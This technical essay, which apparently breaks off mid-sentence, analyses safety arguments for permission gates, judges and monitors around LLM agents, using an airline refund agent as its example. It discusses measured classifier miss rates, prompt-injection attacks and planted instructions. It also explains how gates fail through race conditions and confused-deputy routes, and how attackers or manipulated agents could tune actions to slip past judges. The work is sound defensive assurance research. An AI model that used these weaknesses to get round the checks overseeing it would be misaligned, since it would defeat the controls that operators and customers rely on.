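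The miss rate also depends on the tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or acceptable risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier never sees. Among the actions it did see, the classifier missed 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. Before using either figure, an airline should show that its own engineers give the agent similar tasks.

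Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and made it the default for many users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. People may be more careful with their own projects than these testers were, but the gap is large. Attacks by the safety organisation Apollo Research also exposed weaknesses in the classifier. After Anthropic addressed them, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

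In an outside test of prompt injection described in that post, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models, so the result is weak evidence that the classifier works.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex commands that need to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the reviewer is "not a deterministic security guarantee". In OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, but this figure does not measure how many approvals were mistaken. Claw Times reports that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in OpenAI's tests, which used synthetic cases.

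Ray proved that no method using the same information can improve on the best available trade-off between misses and false blocks. To reduce both, a judge needs better information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide it in *Shall We Approve?* by running each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access. Ordinary code records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it tried to open. A model then decides whether to keep the changes or undo them.

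The researchers built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a predicted effect | 3.9% | 61.8% |
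| The conversation and the observed effect | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command alone and the observed effect | 1.0% | 0% |

When the model could not see a command's effect, it could reduce harm only by blocking a large share of safe commands. A programmed recorder that observes the effect in a trial run takes over part of the model's work, and the airline can test the recorder. The tests included no attacker who knew about the method, and a malicious program could detect the trial run or delay its damage until the run ends.

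### What changes when people fix the rules

If people review the rules that a model has translated, the safety argument for those rules can rest on the review instead of the model. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. Using the translation models' unedited rules, their service approved 2 of 18 wrong answers and 11 of 44 correct ones. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the correct ones. The sample is small enough that a service missing 15% of wrong answers would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 18. Also, only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers.

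Some of the problems had nothing to do with the model's skill. The policy says a delay of at least five hours may qualify for a refund, but it doesn't make clear whether a passenger who flew anyway can claim one. Only the airline can decide what it meant, so a better translator wouldn't help. In another case, one part of the document denies refunds to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later part allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The model had translated both as absolute rules. The mistake came to light when the service reported that, under its own rules, it was impossible for a passenger to have been denied boarding.

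Once people have read and tested the rules, as with LeanGuard's corrected rules, the claim that the rules express the policy depends on that fixed text and their review of it, rather than on how accurately a model translates policies in general. The airline can then replace the model that drafted the rules without revising this part of the safety argument, but it has to review the rules again whenever the policy changes.

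Reviewers can still miss errors, as the faulty human-written specifications in CLEVER showed. The airline should therefore trust the review only as far as new test cases support it, and staff who have not seen the formal rules should supply the answers to those cases. The 13.6% that testers caught in Anthropic's study is a poor guide to how well reviewers of rules will do, because the testers were approving commands in the middle of other work, while a reviewer of rules can spend hours on a page and try out examples.

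Reviewing the rules does not show whether the models that run later are reliable. With Ryanair's corrected rules, the service still depended on three models to translate each answer, and it failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. If the refund gate uses a labeller, the airline has to measure the labeller's errors on real messages.

Sometimes the airline can remove the labeller instead. If customers choose the reason for a refund on a form and attach a document, the adapter can read the reason from a field. A model or a member of staff must still judge whether the document is genuine.

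## When the action checked is not the action carried out

Suppose the airline has measured or removed every learned step in its refund gate, and the gate now decides each refund correctly. A customer can still receive the wrong amount, or the same refund twice, because the gate approves a description of the refund and a different program issues the refund a moment later.

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, states that a gate's guarantee holds only if every relevant call goes through the gate and the state the gate checks is the state at execution. For the refund gate, the gate and the executor must also interpret the call the same way, the tools must do what their contracts specify, and each payment must use only the authority of the customer who asked for it.

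Experience with verified software suggests that errors tend to occur at connections like these. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers, each with a computer-checked proof. They read the code, tested it under bad network and disk conditions, and found 16 bugs.

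| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | The server read one request as several |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing required each request to take effect only once |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

The connecting code and the other interface parts were typically a few hundred lines in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. The researchers searched specifically for protocol mistakes for more than eight months and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. All three systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But an airline with a proved gate should probably spend most of its testing on the code around it.

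### Every consequential call passes through the gate

Engineers call this condition complete mediation. An agent that holds the database password violates it, but a route around the gate can also open after the airline has tested the gate. Suppose the airline later gives the agent a tool that issues travel vouchers, which customers can exchange for cash, or a nightly job resends failed payments from a list that the agent can edit. Either would let the agent move money without a refund call. Huang's guarantee applies to one particular deployment, and adding a tool creates a different one.

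The remedy is to make the last check at the point where the action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the component guarding that point validates the approval again, including whether it has expired or already been used. The airline's payment service could likewise reject any order that lacks a fresh approval from the gate, and the agent's process would never hold payment credentials. An order sent through a forgotten route would then be rejected.

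The airline can also compare its bank statement with the gate's log every day. A payment with no matching approval means that something bypassed the gate. By then the money has gone, but a long record without such payments is evidence for a safety argument.

### The gate and the executor read the call the same way

A tool call is text, and two programs may interpret it differently. An amount written as "1.250" means one and a quarter in English notation and one thousand two hundred and fifty in much of continental Europe. If the gate uses the first convention, it compares €1.25 with the €420 ticket and allows the refund. If the payment service uses the second, the customer receives €1,250, even though both programs work as their developers intended.

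Verdi, one of the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, had a fault of this kind. Its server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands and their arguments, but it did not mark spaces and line breaks that were part of an argument. A client could therefore send one request that the server carried out as several, and later requests then received the wrong answers. The proof still held because it covered only what the server did with commands after separating them.

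In October 2026, security advisories for two coding agents, Mistral Vibe and Roo Code, described approval steps that checked something other than what the agent then ran (Cornelißen, *Coding-Agenten*, 2026).

To prevent such mismatches, the scaffold should interpret the call once, turning the text into a record with fixed fields, such as a whole number of cents and a currency code. The gate should check that record, and the executor should receive the same record instead of the original text. If the scaffold cannot build a correct record, the gate should refuse the call, as LeanGuard did when its adapter mishandled the precision of prices.

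Some old payment systems accept only text, so a second interpretation is unavoidable. The airline can then generate thousands of odd calls and check that both programs extract the same amount, card and booking from each. This method is called differential testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) applied it to compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers, compared the results and reported more than 325 bugs. Nobody has to work out the right answer in advance, but the method misses any mistake that all the programs share.

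### The state checked is the state acted on

A customer asks for the €420 refund in a chat window and, while waiting, asks again in a second window. In each conversation, the gate reads a payment record with no earlier refund and allows the payment. The airline pays €840, although both decisions were correct for the record as it stood when the gate read it.

A system has what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when it checks a condition and assumes it still holds, but the condition changes before the system acts (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025, *Mind the Gap*, citing Bishop and Dilger, 1996). A spending cap can fail this way. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent system has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two operations each request one more. Both are checked against the total of 9, so both go ahead and spending reaches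 11. Human review lengthens the time between check and action, and other operations can use up the budget while a request waits for an answer.

Such errors are often possible. Lilienthal and Hong examined the 66 AgentDojo tasks that involve at least two tool calls and no injection. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that an earlier step had read and that could have changed in between. These are tasks where an error could occur, and the count is only weak evidence of how often one would.

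Together, the countermeasures cut the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. One countermeasure fused pairs of tool calls into a single tool, which shortened the average gap in one test from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The shorter gap makes a collision less likely, but it doesn't allow the airline to claim that double refunds never happen.

Agents that operate web pages have the same problem within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how a page can change after the agent picks a button but before the click arrives, so the click does something else. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), reports that this flaw is common across ten open-source browser agents.

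The facts behind an approval can also change before the action is carried out. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a live run in which one session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. A second session then saved a newer version. Once the first session's change was approved, the software rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation and whether the permission was still valid. These checks passed, so it overwrote the newer version without comparing the file's current revision number with the one the first session had read.

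Comparing revision numbers just before writing is better, but another change can still arrive between the comparison and the write. The two have to happen as one indivisible step, which databases provide as a transaction. If the gate checked revision 7 of a booking, the database should do this:

if revision = 7, record the refund and set revision to 8; otherwise refuse

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested such a check with five models. Each model sent two writes together, both approved at version 7. The first write changed the version, so the second approval was out of date. Without protection, the software applied the second write in all five cases. With a check at the moment of writing, the software refused it every time. Three of the models then obtained a fresh approval, so a refusal does not have to end the task.

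A transaction doesn't help if the record is out of date. Huang distinguishes a rule about the recorded state of a phone contract from a rule about its actual state, and a gate can enforce only the first. If the airline's boarding system reports passengers an hour late, the gate may allow a refund for a flight the customer has already boarded. The airline could hold refunds requested close to departure until the boarding list is complete.

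### LeanGuard's protocol applied to a refund

A transaction covers the airline's own database, but the payment happens at a bank. Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard around a protocol that deals with part of this problem. The protocol would handle the Lisbon refund as follows.

1. The model proposes a refund of €420 for Friday's flight.
2. The adapter takes a snapshot of the booking and attaches a revision mark, a short digest computed from the data that the decision depends on. If the fare or the refund history changes, the mark changes too.
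3. The scaffold shows the customer the flight, the amount and the card, and asks for confirmation. It ties the confirmation to this action and its arguments, this booking, this revision mark and the details on the screen.
4. The gate applies the policy. It accepts the confirmation only if all of these match and nobody has withdrawn or used it.
5. Before calling the payment tool, LeanGuard records a reservation. From then on the gate refuses a second refund for this booking, even though the bank has not yet answered.
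6. The executor sends the payment order.
7. LeanGuard records the outcome as successful, failed or unknown.

The reservation prevents the double refund from two chat windows, as long as both conversations use the same log and the gate checks and reserves in one step. If LeanGuard recorded a refund only after the bank answered, the second request could pass the check in the meantime.

The "unknown" outcome matters when a connection breaks. If the bank's reply never arrives, the bank may or may not have paid, and an automatic retry could pay twice. LeanGuard keeps the reservation, along with any quota it used up, and does not retry. This protects the airline's money, but a customer whose payment failed has to wait until someone checks with the bank.

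The protocol controls the order of only those calls that go through LeanGuard, so an employee at the airport desk can still change the booking between the gate's decision and the payment. To catch that change, the database must compare revisions as part of the write. Once the payment order has been sent, the airline cannot stop it. *Matoi* (2026) notes the same limit in a trial with the code-hosting service GitHub, where withdrawing an approval locally could not recall a request already sent.

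### What a confirmation covers

A safety argument can rely more on the customer's confirmation when it applies to one exact action. If the customer has agreed only to "the refund", the model could use that agreement to cancel the March flight. If the customer has confirmed a screen that names Friday's flight, the gate will block the cancellation of any other flight. The screen also gives the customer a chance to notice if the model proposed the wrong flight from the start. This is one of the few ways a gate can help prevent the wrong Lisbon cancellation.

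*Loop Engineering* (2026) writes out the conditions for a similar approval, designed for coding agents. It treats the approval as a receipt that the system uses up:

receipt is valid ⇔ (the approver is trusted) and (the target matches) and (the version is the current one) and (the action is within the receipt's scope) and (nobody has used the receipt) and (the receipt is still fresh)

Any change to the code after approval invalidates the receipt, and a receipt for a test system does not work on the live one. The operator decides how long a receipt stays fresh. In LeanGuard's tests on DTap, the benchmark of simulated companies, the policy accepted confirmations for up to ten minutes.

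A matching requirement can also be too strict. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a system that at first required an internal identifier to stay the same between approval and action. Other software sometimes regenerated that identifier without changing anything that mattered, and the system then blocked acceptable actions. The airline's revision mark should cover the fare, the payment and the refund history, but not the customer's meal choice.

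In LeanGuard's τ²-bench tests, the faulty consent records came from a separate model call that stood in for the confirmation screen. The proof does not cover this step. In one kind of error, the recorded approval left out a payment limit the customer had set. The airline can avoid this by having the customer press a button on a page that the model cannot write to.

### The tool does what its contract says

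A contract can be accurate but omit something the airline relies on. For example, a payment tool's contract may state that the tool pays a given amount to a given card. If it doesn't also state that the tool pays only once per order, the tool may pay twice when the network delivers the same message twice.

Fonseca and colleagues found this omission in the specification of IronFleet, another of the three systems. IronFleet's code did discard repeated requests, but the specification didn't require it to. The researchers disabled that protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but said they had known about it and did not consider discarding repeated requests part of the property they had set out to prove. Either way, a customer of such a system could easily have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests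 when it did not.

The usual remedy for payments is to give each order a unique number and have the payment service ignore any order whose number it has already processed. The airline should write this behaviour into the contract and test it by sending the same order twice.

Tools can also report a failure as an ordinary answer. When Verdi restarted after a crash, it tried to open a file containing its saved data. If the attempt failed for a temporary reason, such as too many open files, the server treated the saved data as nonexistent and answered requests as if earlier operations had never happened. A refund adapter with this fault would report "no earlier refunds" whenever it could not open the refund history, and the gate would approve a repeat refund. LeanGuard's rule of refusing on missing data works only if the adapter distinguishes "none found" from "could not look".

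Ordinary tests rarely produce such conditions, so Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that creates them. It repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts writes to disk and returns false errors. It also disables parts of a program to test whether verification detects the change. The toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers built it after finding those bugs, so it may detect a smaller share of bugs in new systems.

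When nobody can write a complete contract, the gate can refuse the call. On DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do. Nearly half were general shell commands, and another 835 were orders to buy or sell shares at the market price. This rule seems to have caused few harmless tasks to fail. Agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with LeanGuard that they had completed without it, and the first refusal was due to an undetermined effect in only 67 of them. But these agents could only read data, so other rules usually stopped them first. The rule could cause more failures for an agent with wider permissions.

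A proof about the gate's source code also assumes that the compiler produces machine instructions with the same meaning. Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers, and every one crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of its translation correct.

The researchers found a handful of crashes and six mistranslation bugs in CompCert. All six bugs were in the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. Two more problems arose because the description of the PowerPC processor was incomplete and set no limit on the size of a number that has to fit inside an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty output, so no wrong program resulted.

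About six years of processor time spent on testing found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, which makes the compiled program faster and was covered by the proof. Testing found errors in the same part of every other compiler. After the reports of bugs elsewhere in CompCert, its main developer extended the proof to more of the code that reads the source.

This is strong evidence that the proof worked where it applied. It is weaker evidence for a refund gate, because the random programs contained no text strings or decimal fractions. The airline should test the compiled gate with real card numbers and amounts, in the formats it uses.

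### The authority used belongs to the person who asked

A call can meet all of these conditions and still serve the wrong person. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system let Tymshare's compiler write files in its own directory so that it could store statistics on how customers used it. That directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the records, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the right to write there.

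The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the customer did not. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a particular write.

The refund agent is in the same position. It typically reaches the payment system through a service account that can refund any booking. If a customer gives someone else's booking number, the payment system receives a request from an account with full rights. The dishonest travel agent's planted note works similarly, since it is meant to make the AI agent use the customer's right to a refund for the travel agent's benefit. So does a planted instruction that one AI agent passes to another, as in the Slack test by Peters-Gill and colleagues.

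This can happen without an attacker. In the τ²-bench tests with ordinary simulated customers, LeanGuard stopped 268 calls that would have acted on a record the customer did not own.

The airline could stop the simplest case by adding a rule that the booking must belong to the logged-in customer, but Hardy doubted that adding rules could solve the problem in general. The compiler could not check for every sensitive file, because people kept creating new ones. Each new rule either opened a gap or broke a legitimate program, and the conditions for opening a file at Tymshare eventually needed 14 logical operators.

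Hardy's solution was the capability, the kind of unforgeable value that TACIT uses for access to files. A capability identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and could have given it one for the billing file only if the customer already had one. For refunds, the login system would give the conversation a capability for each of the customer's bookings. The refund tool would accept only these capabilities, so another person's booking number would be useless.

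LeanGuard does something similar with written grants in its DTap tests. Each grant names a person, an organisation, a record, an operation, a destination, a maximum amount and a period of validity. A call must match a grant exactly, with no wildcards. But the test environment did not always keep authorities separate. Sankar and colleagues left out 100 cases in which the agent would have run with the credentials of the administrator who set up the system.

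Exact grants require extra work when one person legitimately acts for another, as when a parent asks for a refund on a child's ticket that a grandparent bought. The airline then needs to let the owner pass on a limited right, such as the right to a single refund of one booking to the original card.

Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities on top of older access rules sometimes had the disadvantages of both. If the airline gives each conversation its own capabilities but keeps the all-powerful service account, any code that can still use the account can refund any booking. The airline must remove that account's general right to pay refunds before its safety argument can rely on the capabilities.

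## How the failure rates of the model and the check combine

Suppose the airline has closed all of these gaps, so that every refund passes through one gate, with current facts and the customer's own authority. The model can still propose an overpayment, and a fault in the gate can still let it through. The safety argument needs an estimate of how often both will happen on the same refund.

Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the gate gives the correct combined rate if the gate was tested on the overpayments that this model actually proposes. For example, if the model proposes an overpayment in 1 of 1,000 refunds, and the gate missed 1 of 1,000 overpayments in such a test, the combined rate is one overpayment per million refunds. But testers usually invent their own examples or collect them elsewhere, and the gate may do much better on those than on the model's own.

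### Why both parts fail on the same cases

Some refunds are hard for both the model and the gate. Suppose 1% of tickets were paid for partly with vouchers and partly in a foreign currency. On these, the model gets the amount wrong one time in ten, and the gate has a one-in-ten chance of missing the error. On all other tickets, neither fails. Averaged over all tickets, each part has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but both fail together on 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 given by multiplying the two rates.

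In general, if p_A and p_B are the average failure rates of two parts, and θ_A and θ_B are their chances of failing on a particular case, then

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for the check too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite careful experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. They add that assessors typically don't know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

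Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for agents, using 560 actions that a gate should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but both missed it in 5.2%. Using judges from different companies helped little. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also cites evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors.

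A judge combined with a set of 174 text-matching rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The actions that are hard for rules seem to differ from those that are hard for models. But the pair missed only seven actions, and Yang's formal tests did not establish independence. Also, no attacker adapted to the rules, and anyone who knows them can write an action that none of them matches.

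A part's own miss rate also doesn't predict how much it adds. Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when passing an action to a person counted as a miss. The extra rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had let through. An airline deciding whether to add a second check should therefore count the harmful proposals that the first check misses and the second stops.

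It is hard to measure whether a good check's failures are correlated with those of other safeguards, because it produces too few misses to compare. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that one safeguard blocked 96% of attacks, and its measured correlation with every other safeguard fell towards zero as a result. The correlation was low because the safeguard rarely failed, so it is not evidence of independence.

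### The bound for a check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities without requiring the failures to be independent. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which shuts down the reactor if either of two channels signals for a shutdown. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

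For a channel like the second one, they replace the failure rate with the probability that the channel is not perfect. "Perfect" here means that the channel will never have the critical failure in question, however long it runs, though it may have other defects.

Let A be the model, which fails when it proposes an overpayment, and let B be the gate. There are four possible combinations for a given refund:

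- The model proposes a correct amount and the gate is perfect. No overpayment happens.
- The model proposes a correct amount and the gate is imperfect. Again, no overpayment happens.
- The model proposes an overpayment and the gate is perfect. The gate blocks it.
- The model proposes an overpayment and the gate is imperfect. The gate may or may not block it.

Only the last combination can do harm. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect gate misses every overpayment. This gives

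P(overpayment) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

Whether the gate is imperfect is a fixed fact about its code, and it is the same for every refund. Learning that the gate has a fault somewhere therefore says nothing about whether the model will get this particular refund wrong. By contrast, learning that the gate has failed on this refund would suggest that the refund is a hard one. If p_A is the model's failure rate and p_B is now the probability that the gate is imperfect, the two events are independent once these values are known, so

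P(overpayment) ≤ p_A × p_B

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or one overpayment in 100,000 refunds. The 0.01 is the probability that the gate has any fault that lets an overpayment through, not its miss rate, so it needs different evidence, such as a short program, a proof and a specification that people have checked. A single missed overpayment in the final tests would invalidate the claim. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for well-assured software.

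In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one can spread to the other. If the model often gets refunds wrong, reviewers may suspect that the airline's policy is unclear, and that the gate's specification has misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby cover such shared causes with a separate probability C and assume that the system always fails when one is present. Writing P_A and P_B for the reviewers' estimates without shared causes, the bound becomes

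C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

With C = 0.00001 and the same values as before, the total is about 0.00002, or one overpayment in 50,000 refunds. Improving the gate soon stops helping, because the total can't fall below C. If P_A and P_B were both 0.0001, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby take their value of C from the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared causes. An airline would have trouble defending such a small figure if the model and the gate rely on the same booking database, since one wrong record can cause both to fail.

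The bound also doesn't help with requirements that the gate cannot decide. No gate can tell which Lisbon flight the customer meant, so for that requirement the gate is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1, and the bound equals the model's own error rate. Likewise, p_B is 1 for a judge that is known to miss some violations. Calibrating the judge limits its average miss rate, but p_B stays at 1 because the judge is still known to be imperfect.

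### Checks that are almost perfect

Failure-free operation is weak evidence of perfection, because a gate that fails once in a billion refunds would have the same clean record as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore ask only that the second channel be "quasi-perfect", meaning that its failure rate is below a small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that it does not meet this standard, the bound becomes

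ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The first term accounts for the chance that a quasi-perfect gate fails. If ε is one in a million and the other values are unchanged, the bound rises only from 10 to about 11 overpayments per million refunds.

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that the system will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system might face 100 demands in 50 years, so an ε of about one in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that it will handle them all. A gate checking a million refunds would need an ε of about one in 100 million for the same confidence.

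### Attackers who control the proposals

Both bounds treat refund requests as random draws from the airline's normal business. An attacker who has planted text that the model obeys can make it propose an overpayment every time. The model's factor p_A is then 1, and the first bound becomes

P(overpayment) ≤ 1 × p_B = 0.01

The model's good record no longer supports the safety claim, which now depends entirely on the gate. Replacing the model with a better-behaved one would strengthen the claim only if the airline could show that the new model resists attackers who adapt to it.

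This 1% is the chance that the gate has a fault, not the share of attacks that will succeed. If the airline built many gates in the same way, about one in a hundred would have a fault, and an attacker who found it could keep using it until the airline noticed.

Quasi-perfection gives less protection against an attacker than it does in normal business. The small ε is an average over ordinary requests, but an attacker can search for a rare request on which the gate fails and then send only that. Against such an attacker, the safety argument depends on either a gate with no faults or a separate limit on how much money can leave before someone investigates.

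### Failure over many steps

An agent on a long job may make hundreds of tool calls, and a single harmful one may be enough to cause an accident. Ray gives a formula for this. Let q be the chance that a proposal is harmful, β the gate's miss rate and H the number of steps. A harmful action gets through at any given step with probability qβ, so the chance that at least one gets through in the whole run is

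1 − (1 − qβ)^H

If 1% of proposals are harmful, the gate misses 2% of those and the run has 100 steps, the risk is about 2%.

The formula assumes that each proposal is equally likely to be harmful regardless of what happened earlier, that the gate's mistakes at different steps are independent, and that a refusal doesn't change what the model proposes next. Dependence between steps alone cannot push the risk above H × q × β, which is also 2% here, but that limit holds only if q and β are the true averages for this agent running with this gate.

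The miss rate is the more fragile of the two rates. An attacker could try out harmful proposals on a copy of the gate and keep the ones that tend to pass. If this raises β to 0.5, the risk for the same 100 steps is about 39%. A rise of that size is realistic for a judge, as Ray's tests with added text showed. An attacker may also raise q. If all 100 proposals are harmful, even a 2% miss rate gives an 87% chance that at least one gets through.

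The formula does not fit a programmed gate, because the gate gives the same result whenever the call and the facts are the same. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a refused call, but a harmful call that passes once will pass every time until the facts change.

### When the model improves

Selection can also happen without an attacker. Training teaches a model to avoid certain mistakes, and those that remain may be the ones its monitor is bad at catching. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator.

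A neural network drove the car. A separate monitor, written as ordinary code, detected obstacles from laser measurements and applied the emergency brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor able to brake during the last two seconds before a crash, to count how many of the same crashes it prevented.

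The table compares the second saved version with the fifth.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal traffic** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| **Twice as many vehicles** | | |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
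| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The later network was safer than the earlier one when driving on its own but crashed more often when paired with the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent. Averaged over four traffic conditions, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Someone who assumed the monitor would perform as well as it had with the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

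Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. The simulated car was far less safe than any real product, and the study followed only one course of training. The researchers did not train the network on the monitor's alerts, and they suggest that future work test whether doing so would make the effect worse.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound would still hold with a different driver, because it does not depend on the share of crashes that the monitor prevents. It assumes that an imperfect monitor prevents none, and whether a monitor is perfect does not depend on the driver. But the bound is not useful for this monitor, which failed to prevent many crashes. An airline that replaces its model can likewise keep relying on its estimate of the chance that a gate is perfect, as long as the gate, its specification and its connections stay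 the same. If the airline relies instead on a measured miss rate, it has to test the new model and the gate together.

### Refusals that change later proposals

A gate also affects what the agent does next, and even a refusal that follows the specification can cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. During a series of stalls the aircraft did roll that fast, and the monitor's alarm triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but a fast roll was a poor indicator of faulty data.

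A refusal's effects are harder to predict when the agent can try something else. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically without a gate, and a judge scores their proposals equally well. After a refusal, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. No test without the gate can distinguish them, but the second would be much harder for the same gate to control.

To measure such effects, Ray ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two judges as the gate.

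| Gate | Calls refused | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Strict judge | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |
| Lenient judge | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |

The strict judge clearly reduced successful attacks, but only by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the strict judge cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient judge's overall effect on attacks could be due to chance.

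Ray then reran the 389 tasks from the three groups in which attacks had succeeded, and compared the outcomes task by task. With the strict judge, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. With the lenient judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation is that blocking one action can send the agent down a different path, on which another attack succeeds.

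Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation. Without any gate, successful attacks on the same tasks fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second, because the model's output was not perfectly repeatable. The fact that 22 attacks appeared only with the lenient judge is therefore weak evidence that the gate caused them. It is still a good reason to test an agent with its gate switched on, and to repeat the ungated runs to measure this variation.

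LeanGuard's tests include the more ordinary case of an agent that is trying to help its customer when the gate blocks its call. When Sankar and colleagues told agents only that a call had not run, they often tried again. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. When the refusal also included the broken rule and a hint, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions, or about 1.4 attempts per action.

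Across all five models, explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The agents also recovered more often, by meeting the missing requirement, such as getting the customer's confirmation, and then carrying out the action properly. Recoveries rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions. Many of the remaining refused actions were calls that the policy would never allow.

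A manipulated agent can also learn from an explanation what it has to change. LeanGuard can give one without much risk because its gate takes facts from the database, so the agent cannot satisfy a rule just by asserting that the customer has agreed. The same explanation from a judge that reads the agent's own text could help the agent write a more convincing excuse. An airline that uses such a judge should measure the judge's miss rate on second and third attempts as well as the first.

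### Harm spread over many runs

Many gates start each run with no memory of the previous ones. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, study agents that work unattended for long periods, repeatedly finding new tasks, carrying them out and saving notes for later. If a defence stops 95% of attacks on a single run and its failures are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in 14 runs is

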